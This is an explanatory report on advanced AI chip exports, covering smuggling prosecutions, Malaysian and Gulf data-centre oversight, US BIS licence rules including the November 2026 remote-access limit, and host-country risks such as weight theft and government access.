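The case became a crisis for Nvidia in November 2026, when reports appeared that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. According to Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026), he acknowledged an affair in a letter to employees that did not name the woman, and resigned on 12 November.

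Reuters could not verify the claims of spying. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the evidence so far pointed to someone who passed on information rather than a trained spy, according to NTV's *Nvidia CEO'su istifa etmişti. Megaspeed dosyası kamuoyuna açıldı* (2026).

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as CEO on 23 November, the day the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed. The board said it was satisfied about his candour after talking with him, and that senior US officials had given it confidence that his return posed no risk to national security. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not name the officials. The board is still investigating whether a foreign intelligence service targeted him, according to TheWrap's *Jensen Huang Returns as Nvidia CEO After Scandal-Plagued Exit*.

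Neither his resignation nor his return shows whether Nvidia let chips reach China. But the scandal sped up enforcement. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for two years and blacklisted it within two weeks of the news, after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. Nvidia also formed a board committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer. House Democrats are investigating whether the company influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

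### What prosecutors have shown

The United States has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In one of the best-supported cases, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s supplied by a company called Hao Global as having reached China, based on a plea deal. Those chips make up only about 1.1 percent of the total in Epoch AI's list of alleged cases.

The largest indictment accuses several Super Micro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. Prosecutors say the front company could not have stored or used that many servers, and that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025 alone. Epoch AI's estimate will be much better supported if a jury accepts this, but about half of its alleged total will be in doubt if the case collapses.

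Controls can also fail outside the host country. Super Micro is American, and police recently arrested a Californian accused of smuggling $300 million worth of chips.

### What host governments check

Malaysia has taken the most public action, under American pressure. In March 2025 Washington asked it to track every shipment of Nvidia chips, and Malaysia's trade minister set up a task force with the digital minister, according to Fortune (2025). Since July 2025, anyone moving high-performance American AI chips out of or through Malaysia has needed a permit. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth $13 million that had been declared as computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers' value equals about 0.2 percent of the value of the GPUs Malaysia imported in early 2025.

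On 12 November 2026 the present trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the law would require data centres to disclose who operates them, how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. He acknowledged that some tenants had rented space, imported chips and re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Operators would also pay for reserved power they do not use, making it expensive to keep an empty hall as cover for imports.

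Comparing imports with power use could catch large diversions. The 50,000 chips that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites would have used about 100 MW, which is hard to overlook, but a few hundred smuggled chips would use less than 1 MW. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* adds that a B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and an H100 at 700, that chips often sit in storage before installation, and that only a physical count would be conclusive. Power records also don't show who rents the chips.

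For now the government does not know who rents the hosted chips. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), operators have never had to name their customers, and most have promised them confidentiality. A company that only rents out space and power may not know who uses its tenants' chips. The ministry is collecting the information, but the data-centre bill will not reach parliament until 2027, and the disclosure rules will cover only GPUs under US export controls.

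Malaysia's response to Speedmatrix changed quickly. On 12 November, Johari saw no law that would allow an investigation if the company had bought the chips for its own data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether the company had re-exported any. After the blacklisting, the government advised operators not to host or serve the seven listed companies, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026).

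Malaysia has reasons to avoid going further than Washington demands. Data centres and cloud services made up more than a third of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, and China was among its largest foreign investors, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But American customers may replace some of the Chinese demand. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand to shift towards companies without Chinese links, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026).

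Singapore is outside this comparison's three groups and matters here mainly because many of these companies have their headquarters there. It opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in February 2025 and withheld Alice Huang's passport that year, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). It has since barred her from returning, and its investigations of Megaspeed and six people continue.

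Fulcrum considers Thailand more exposed than Malaysia and argues that many governments in the region lack the staff and expertise to trace who owns a company and who uses its chips. Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war* reports that in May 2026 US authorities accused a Bangkok firm with ties to Thailand's national AI programme of helping to divert billions of dollars' worth of servers.

### The Gulf and allied countries

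No Gulf company appears in Epoch AI's list of alleged smugglers. But the list ends in 2025, and the first batch of chips under the 2025 agreement with the UAE had only just arrived by May 2026. The United States had approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, while Malaysia imported perhaps 190,000 in four months. The Gulf is therefore mostly untested, and G42's former ties to China are a reason not to rule out future smuggling there.

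Inspectors could count chips more easily in the Gulf than in Malaysia's 55 operating data centres, because a few large companies, most of them close to the state, will hold nearly all the Gulf's chips. But a government that owns the operator also decides whether inspectors may come in. Remote access will be harder to police as the campus in Abu Dhabi fills up, because much of its capacity will have to go to foreign customers.

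Allied countries host Chinese customers too. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. By ChinaTalk's conversion, that is equivalent to more than 37,000 H100s, about twenty times the computing power covered by Hao Global's plea deal. Close ties with Washington may make smuggling less likely, but the Japanese provider had no obvious reason to turn down a contract that most lawyers would have considered legal.

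ChinaTalk's estimate also includes Chinese rentals in European and American data centres, which are even harder to measure. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. Nvidia reportedly told its cloud partners to limit Chinese customers to 49 percent of new business.

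## Export rules and licences: how Washington ranks host countries

The United States controls where most of the world's advanced AI chips may go. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, has changed the terms several times since October 2023. Together, its rules and licences amount to a public ranking of host countries.

### The Gulf and the missile list

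BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 contains close allies. The D groups contain countries that worry American officials, with D:1 covering national security in general, D:4 missile technology and D:5 countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

The first controls on AI chips, in October 2022, targeted China. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirements to countries in groups D:1 and D:4, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt and Vietnam. BIS had seen Chinese companies using third countries to obtain restricted goods, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023).

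The Gulf states were on the missile list before anyone planned large AI data centres there. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were in none of these three groups, so their companies could buy the same chips without a licence. This probably helps explain why Chinese companies rented so much compute in Johor and so little in Abu Dhabi.

### The three tiers of January 2025

Days before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries worldwide into three tiers.

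| Tier | Countries | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan | Almost no limits |
| 2 | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Kenya, the UAE and Saudi Arabia | Licences, within a national cap |
| 3 | China, Macau and the other arms-embargoed countries | Refusal expected |

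Several NATO members, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the middle tier, so a treaty alliance with the United States was not enough to put a country in the top tier.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000. A middle-tier country could receive about 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A 100 MW site with 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, at 54,000 TPP each, would have needed 1.89 billion TPP, more than twice the country's allowance for all three years.

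Middle-tier countries could get more chips in three ways. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP per customer per year needed no licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. A company based in a middle-tier country could apply to become a "national validated end user", which would have let it build up to about 320,000 H100s' worth of compute in a country by the end of 2027, equal to about 270 MW of GB300s.

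Companies from the United States and top-tier countries could apply to become "universal validated end users", which needed only one authorisation to build data centres around the world, according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI compute in the United States and top-tier countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

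The caps favoured American owners even in countries Washington trusted less. An American company with 10 GW worldwide could have put 700 MW in the UAE, while G42 could have had about 270 MW.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. It kept the older licence requirement for most Gulf states but lifted the new one for India and Malaysia, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

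The caps would have made a large difference in Malaysia, which imported perhaps 190,000 Nvidia chips in the first four months of 2025. Even if all of them were H100s, that was nearly four times the country's three-year cap. American companies with their own authorisations could have exceeded the cap, but local cloud companies that rented computing power to Chinese customers could hardly have grown as they did.

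### Licences for the Gulf

The Trump administration replaced the tiers with separate deals. In November 2025, the Commerce Department announced in its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that the UAE's G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. That many chips would fill about 100 MW of data centre capacity. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, according to Just Security.

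The licences depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that the department did not publish. The Middle East Institute, which supported the sales, asked the department to publish them so that other buyers and data-centre operators could plan around the same standards. Outsiders also cannot judge how strict the unpublished requirements were.

Just Security reports that Commerce approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. On the day of the announcement, the Emirati ambassador linked the partnership to his country's spending on American data centres, energy and chip factories (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*).

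On 23 November 2026 the United States approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, almost nine times as many as each of the first two licences allowed. Up to 200,000 will go to American-owned data centres in Qatar and the rest to Qai, the state AI company, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Qai's share alone is about three times what G42 and Humain each received a year earlier, though Qatar has built much less than the UAE.

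The main published condition for Qatar therefore concerns who owns the data centres. Washington approved the sale on the day it blacklisted Megaspeed, four days after tightening the rules for Southeast Asia.

Two other programmes encourage countries to use American technology. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump ordered in July 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and software to foreign buyers. Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that began that December, works with partner countries to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Singapore, Qatar and the UAE have signed its declaration. Singapore still became subject to a new licence requirement eleven months after joining.

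### The UAE's promotion in July 2026

On 10 July 2026 BIS took the UAE off the missile list and moved it to Group A:5. BIS gave its reasons in *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). The United States and the UAE have worked together against Iran for decades, and the UAE played "a key role" in the American campaign against Iran in 2026. The UAE has been a Major Defense Partner since September 2024, is the largest American trading partner in the Middle East and has more than $1 trillion invested in the United States.

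BIS also praised the UAE's export controls. The bureau's export control officer there works with the Emirati authorities to stop smugglers from using the country's ports and airlines.

For AI chips, the promotion is narrower than it sounds. BIS normally asks for no licence when chips go to an A:5 country, but it kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients:

| Recipient | Licence-free AI chips | Other benefits of A:5 status |
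|---|---|---|
| Emirati government agencies | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | Only if BIS approves them | Only if BIS approves them |

The other benefits include easier access to military equipment, satellites and data-centre security gear such as thermal cameras. National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticises press coverage that described all of these goods as licence-free, because the rule mainly widens access to licence exceptions that have their own conditions.

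A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense Department normally reviews export licences but has no stated role in these decisions. A former Commerce official told Reuters that the administration would no longer have room for internal debate about G42's chips (Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*). BIS also said it intended to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX.

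G42 and Core42 have to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. The rule does not define "American company". June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that becoming one could mean moving the headquarters, accepting an American parent or changing the shareholders. She expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the status without restructuring.

Missing the deadline would probably not cut off G42's supply. G42 could reapply for approval and expect an answer within 30 days, or apply for ordinary licences. BIS now presumes that it will approve licences for the UAE, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But a new administration could change any of these terms.

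### Objections to the July rule

The UAE is the only A:5 country outside the multilateral export control regimes, in which governments promise one another to restrict the same sensitive goods. Its own promises on export controls are mostly to Washington.

Just Security objects that Washington lost leverage when G42 no longer needed a licence. The earlier licences limited how Chinese companies could use Emirati data centres remotely, and those limits lapsed. Washington also lost some of its ability to check how well the sites protect model weights. In return, the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its ties to China or Russia, though it reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42.

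The rule covers two state-backed Emirati companies for nine months and expressly excludes other state-owned corporations unless BIS approves them. Just Security therefore overstates the rule's scope when it writes that state-backed Emirati companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips.

The most serious allegation involves World Liberty Financial, which the Trumps founded with help from the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy. An Emirati buyer acquired 49 percent of it before the first licences in November 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says the buyer was the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX, a description that fits Sheikh Tahnoun. She accused the administration of giving his companies special treatment despite reported concerns about diversion to China.

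The timing raises the question of whether the purchase led to the rule, but neither Warren nor Just Security has shown that it did. The Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters. The UAE's help in the war could explain much of the decision, and Park also points to its defence status and its co-operation with American export officers. Still, outsiders have good reason to doubt the official explanation when a decision affects a business partner of the president's family.

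Saudi Arabia's Humain got the same first licence as the UAE's G42, but Saudi Arabia stayed on the missile list. Park notes that it lacks the UAE's defence status, reached its AI agreement six months later and may co-operate less with American export officers. She doubts that ties to China explain the difference, because both countries have them. Her explanations for why BIS treated the two countries differently are plausible, but they remain guesses because the July rule doesn't mention Saudi Arabia.

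### The worldwide rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally cancelled the Diffusion Rule, including its control on the weights of the most powerful closed models, and added two licence requirements.

A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country more than 12 million TPP of compute. The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

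Chinese customers at a site and at any linked data centres, which share work and data over a network, all count towards the same total. Rentals through an intermediary also count, such as when a company in Dubai rents the chips to train a model for a user in Shanghai. The requirement can also apply after delivery, because BIS treats a change to a restricted use as a new transfer (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)).

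Sellers have to collect evidence of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. If the data centre refuses to provide it, BIS presumes the seller knows about a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt. That could help with the problem in Malaysia, where operators have promised their tenants confidentiality, because an operator that keeps the promise may not get any more chips.

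An exception covers data centres that provide Chinese customers with compute only for recommendation systems, such as those that rank products or videos. It does not cover compute for systems that generate text, images or code.

The second requirement covers advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to use them for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if their suppliers report each month which chips they shipped, how many and to whom. Local companies must apply for licences, which BIS decides case by case. It considers the effect on American security, the quality of the country's own export controls and how well the country works with BIS, according to National Law Review (2026).

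| Host | Local companies | American companies |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Canada, Finland, Norway, Japan, India | No licence | No licence |
| UAE | No licence for approved recipients; for others, approval presumed | No licence for eight approved companies; for others, approval presumed |
| Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Vietnam | Licence, approval presumed | Licence, approval presumed |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Licence, decided case by case | No licence, monthly reports |
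| China | Refusal presumed, except for some weaker chips | The same |

The table omits the worldwide limit on Chinese customers, which can apply in every row. Under the rules it lists, a Singaporean cloud company is in a weaker position than a Saudi or Vietnamese one, since BIS presumes approval for the other two. BIS also decides case by case on some weaker chips for China itself, a policy introduced in January 2026 by *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A Malaysian company asking for GB300s therefore faces the same formal standard of review as a Chinese one asking for certain older chips, though BIS may decide the two very differently.

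For a local developer in Johor, the wait for a licence could matter as much as the decision. In the Carnegie model, delay costs a 100 MW site about $45 million a month, and a nearby American competitor would not have to wait.

### How much is 12 million TPP?

By National Law Review's count, 12 million TPP is about 758 of Nvidia's H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s. Each of Nvidia's GB300 racks holds 72 B300s, so a data centre's Chinese customers could together rent at most three racks without a licence.

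A 100 MW site with 35,000 GB300s reaches the limit when Chinese customers use about 0.6 percent of its chips, which would draw well under 1 MW. If the whole 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi counted as linked, it would reach the limit when they used one chip in almost 8,000. But OpenAI, Microsoft and G42 may run separate networks there, and each network could then have its own allowance.

The limit is also far too low for training a frontier model. Dividing TPP by 16 bits gives the speed at a precision commonly used in training, so 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. The Diffusion Rule's control on model weights started at 10²⁶ training operations. Chips at the limit would take more than four years to reach that total, even if they always ran at full speed. The 36,000 B200s that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia could reach it in about two weeks under the same ideal assumption.

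That contract is 108 times the limit. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan is 45 times the limit, so the rule affects allied countries too. A data centre that already served Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue serving them.

The limit does not stop a Chinese company from renting 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators. The company could not easily train one large model across those sites, and sites that began to work as one system would count as linked. But it could answer chatbot requests at each site separately, so the rule is likely to restrict Chinese training abroad more than inference.

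The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. The new rule is less strict than this suggests, because it limits only Chinese use of a data centre, while the old allowance applied to a customer's purchases. A site with no Chinese customers has no limit under the worldwide rule.

### Does it restore the limits in the UAE?

In law, the new limit largely applies even to companies approved under the July rule, because that approval never overrode BIS's separate controls on how chips are used. G42 can still buy chips without a licence for its other customers. But if Nvidia knows that a G42 data centre gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP, it needs a licence to ship there. The same limit covers Microsoft and OpenAI, because the worldwide rule makes no exception for American operators, according to WilmerHale's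 *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Just Security's July warning about Chinese remote access predates the November rule and is now partly out of date. Its other objections still stand. The rule does not bring back the reporting and security conditions attached to G42's first licence, and it still lets Chinese companies rent small amounts of computing power.

Enforcement is probably weaker too. With a licence, officials could examine the buyer and set terms before any chips left the United States. Now the seller must ask G42 about its customers, and BIS may not see the answers unless it demands them. A seller has a reason not to ask too many questions if it wants more orders. Chinese companies can also apply through an operator for a licence to rent more, and BIS has promised only to consider each case.

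Under the July rule, chips for the UAE are licence-free only if the final recipient and every end user are approved. A customer that rents computing time over a network would not normally count as an end user, because it never receives the chips. In November, however, BIS described a company that uses more than half of a data centre's compute as its main "remote end user". If BIS applied that language to the July rule, a G42 site that rented most of its compute to, say, an Indian company might need a licence for its chips.

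### Can BIS regulate rented compute?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises BIS's rules, covers the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over cloud access to AI chips. WilmerHale notes that Congress never passed the bill, and doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the new rule.

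BIS can answer that it is regulating chips and their use. It has long been able to require a licence for an ordinary component if the buyer will put it in a missile, and a condition on new chips works in much the same way. That argument is strongest when a seller knows that the data centre it is about to ship chips to will serve Chinese customers.

Washington's control is weaker over chips already abroad. BIS says that a data centre makes an in-country transfer when it starts renting to Chinese companies above the limit, even though the chips do not move or change owner. WilmerHale could not find which prohibition the required licence would lift for data centres that were already serving Chinese customers. The only stated penalty for operators without a licence is possible restrictions on future exports. Companies that need more chips will take that seriously, but one that plans to leave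 the business may not.

There is sharper disagreement over whether companies already needed a licence. BIS claims that its October 2023 rule required one when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and says that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such claims "contestable". According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS had warned in May 2025 only that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for military-intelligence uses or weapons of mass destruction.

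If renting was already illegal, it is odd that the warning was about weapons. BIS could reply that the warning covered customers of any size, while the 2023 rule applied only to a data centre's main user. But a court may be reluctant to punish companies based on an interpretation that BIS announced three years later.

A complaint about procedure would be less likely to succeed. BIS issued the rule without first asking for comments, but the 2018 Act exempts its export rules from the usual requirement to do so. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold.

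The rule's origin is still unusual. The announcement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that BIS acted "at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which also wrote the text. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule. Operators cannot be sure that BIS will enforce it as firmly as its drafters intended.

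### What earns a country better terms

Alliance with the United States mattered most in January 2025, when nearly all the top-tier countries were long-standing allies, and it has counted for less since. Thailand and Brazil are designated major non-NATO allies, but both now need licences for their own companies' chips. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have the same designation and get easier terms, although BIS has kept them on the missile list. Israel is outside A:5, and the November rule disrupts its chip designers, who cannot qualify for a status that makes it easier to have advanced chips made (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)).

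Investment in the United States now matters more to how Washington treats host countries than it did in 2023. BIS lists the UAE's $1 trillion investment among its reasons for promoting the country, and Commerce used the licences to press for more. Malaysia and Indonesia cannot invest on that scale, and Canada and Japan, which can, have never needed to do so to get better treatment.

American ownership is the most consistent advantage. It raised the caps under the Diffusion Rule, and up to two-thirds of Qatar's chips are reserved for American companies. It exempts eight companies in the UAE and American firms in Southeast Asia and Brazil. G42 also needs it to keep its status. Washington can investigate an American company's managers and seize its assets in the United States, which is much harder with a foreign company.

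But an American headquarters does not rule out misuse, as the charges against Super Micro employees suggest. The exemption also lets Oracle, which runs a cluster for ByteDance in Johor, import chips into Malaysia without a licence, so only the worldwide limit prevents a Chinese customer from using them.

The diversion record explains why the four Southeast Asian countries are on the November list. Brazil's place on it is harder to explain, because none of the best-known cases involves Brazil. Japan is not on the list despite a large Chinese rental there, though most lawyers thought renting there broke no rule.

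BIS threatens countries that tolerate evasion of its export controls with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower place in its country groups. It also considers a country's own controls when it decides on licences, so Malaysia's plan to make data centres disclose their GPUs and power use could improve its position. The UAE has already benefited from BIS's good opinion of its controls, despite the allegation that G42 passed technology to Huawei in 2022.

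None of these rules accounts for the risk that a data centre will be bombed. BIS counted the UAE's part in the war in the country's favour, although Iran had struck Amazon's data centres there in March. Park told EnterpriseAM that exposure to attack was a fair question to raise about access to chips. A:5 status measures how much Washington trusts a government, not how safe a data centre would be in that country.

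The ranking can also change faster than a data centre can pay for itself. Since October 2023 Washington has required licences for the UAE, announced a national cap that never took effect, gone back to licences, and then moved the country to Group A:5 with a deadline for its main AI company. An owner who started building in Abu Dhabi today and replaced the chips every four years would need new ones around 2032 and 2036, under future US presidents. Companies in Britain, Canada and Japan have needed no licence for ordinary purchases under any version of the rules.

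## Policy assessments: theft, legal reach and dependence on the host

Export licences control who can buy chips, but they cannot stop a spy from copying a model, a foreign government from demanding access to a server, or a host from threatening to cut off the electricity. The Carnegie model also omits these risks, and nobody has yet reliably estimated their cost. Brookings described them in an August 2026 scoping paper for a nine-month research project.

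Brookings discusses theft and sabotage, the host's legal powers, and long-term dependence on the host. It treats physical attack, which Iran had already carried out against Amazon, as a separate risk that no agreement with a host government can remove.

Brookings has so far only posed the questions, without estimating how likely each risk is or how much damage it could do. It plans to publish those assessments, along with a framework for comparing countries, by about May 2027. Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres in many of these countries, helps fund the project.

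### Theft and sabotage

Brookings names foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and site workers as possible attackers. They could copy model weights, damage equipment or software, or use hidden access to spy on users or change how a model behaves. Intelligence services have targeted foreign telecom networks for decades, but Brookings thinks AI data centres are different because so much value sits in one building and a loss could quickly become a strategic disadvantage.

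Weights are easier to steal than chips. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100s are portable enough to smuggle, while the Cerebras WSE-3, a far larger chip, is much harder to take. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A thief could also send the weights out over the network in under two days at 100 megabits per second, a rate that a large site might not notice.

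The owner can make this harder by limiting outgoing traffic. A site that sends a million text replies an hour, at 5 kilobytes each, needs only about 11 megabits per second. At that speed the theft would take more than two weeks and leave no capacity for customers. But the limit would have to be looser at a site that produces video or sends training checkpoints abroad, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a copy on a drive.

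A hacker in Beijing can attack a server in Texas as easily as a server in Abu Dhabi, so the risk of remote theft is a weak reason to build at home. Location matters more for attacks from inside, because the host government issues work permits, oversees the telecom network and can put pressure on staff whose families live there. The host government, even an allied one, may also want the model weights for itself.

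CSIS warns that hosting model weights abroad makes theft more likely, particularly if a site's security is poor. But the commercial-grade security that G42 showed CSIS researchers is also normal in America, so hosting abroad adds to a security problem that developers have not solved at home.

Sabotage may be harder to detect than theft. A developer can detect changes to a finished model's weights by comparing its digital fingerprint with the original's. During training there is no finished original to compare, so tampering with the data or software might go unnoticed. A badly trained model could also set the developer back months, whereas a damaged copy of a finished model is easy to replace.

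### What a host government can demand

Governments can also get access by law. Brookings points out that even close allies have their own surveillance laws and intelligence interests. These powers vary widely between countries such as Britain, Saudi Arabia and India.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The order came under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which forbids companies to disclose such orders. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of building a backdoor. American officials objected, and in August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand. That autumn the press reported a new order limited to British users.

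Section 69 of India's Information Technology Act 2000 lets the government order anyone in charge of a computer to help decrypt the information on it. Anyone who refuses can be jailed for up to seven years. The permitted grounds include national security, public order and the investigation of any offence. A committee of senior officials reviews the orders, whereas a British order needs a judge's approval before it takes effect.

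Saudi Arabia controls data centres through several regulators. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes a cybersecurity authority and a communications regulator that both check compliance. Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the kingdom's data authority proposed that organisations store personal data inside the country and report every breach within 72 hours, whether or not it could cause harm. Organisations could still transfer data abroad under existing rules. A company that objected to a Saudi order would be less likely to get help from an independent court than it would in Britain or India.

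The Apple case suggests that building elsewhere does not put a company beyond a country's law. Britain had power over Apple because Apple sells there, regardless of where its servers are. A data centre gives the government more ways to apply pressure, since police can enter the building and arrest the manager. Apple could also withdraw a feature within weeks, but a company cannot move a $6 billion site.

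The British and Indian parliaments wrote their laws with messages and files in mind. It is unclear whether a government could use the laws to obtain model weights, though India's covers any information stored on a computer, which looks broad enough. Encryption would be only a partial defence. A cloud company can let customers hold the keys to their own files, but the chips have to decrypt a model's weights to run it.

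### Data embassies

One answer to these legal risks is the data embassy, a site under the law and control of a foreign country. Estonia set up the first in Luxembourg in 2017 as a backup of its national data, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*. Emirati officials also want to offer data embassies.

A "digital embassy" does not automatically have the legal protection of an embassy. The diplomacy scholar Jovan Kurbalija, cited in Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept*, points out that the 1961 Vienna Convention defines an embassy by its work of representing a state and negotiating for it, which a data centre does not do. Its immunity therefore has to come from a separate agreement with the host, and is only as strong as that agreement.

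Saudi Arabia has drafted the most ambitious version, a Global AI Hub Law that would create three kinds of hub, each a data centre or a separate part of one (Pinsent Masons, *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law*).

| Hub | Who would use it | Whose law would apply | What it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | One foreign government | Set by treaty, with immunities for staff, premises and data | Agreement between the two states |
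| Extended | A foreign operator | The foreign country's | Agreement between the two states, and a guarantee that the operator will comply |
| Virtual | A service provider's customers | The customer's home country's, for the customer's content | The provider's choice of that country's law |

According to Bird & Bird's *KSA*, foreign courts could order a provider in a virtual hub to disclose or preserve a customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce final orders. An American developer that rented space in such a hub could presumably keep its weights under American law, because they would count as a customer's software or data. It is less clear what would happen to a model owned by the provider.

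The draft would also let the Saudi authorities act against a virtual hub if they reasonably thought its content might harm the kingdom or another state. The Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security, or if the two countries broke off diplomatic relations. Protection would therefore be weakest in a serious dispute, when the customer would need it most.

After a termination, the law's protections would last at least 120 days so that users could move. That is long enough to copy data or a model but far too short to replace the computing power, since a new 100 MW site takes about two years in the United States.

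The law is not in force. The public consultation closed in May 2025, and CMS still describes the law as an unenacted draft. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy*, published in July 2026, does not include it in its list of new Saudi AI policies.

In May 2026 the World Economic Forum and the consultancy Bain published a model for digital embassies in *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty*. It covers where data stays, who has access, audits, encryption and how a customer can leave, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026). Governments can use it as a checklist, but it is not binding.

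### Could the Gulf become another Taiwan?

A host also has power over the owner because the site is expensive to leave. Brookings warns that a government could use that power in a diplomatic dispute, and compares the danger, with reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. It thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated, but sees a similar problem if training clusters that are slow to rebuild gather in a few places abroad, where the United States might then feel obliged to defend them.

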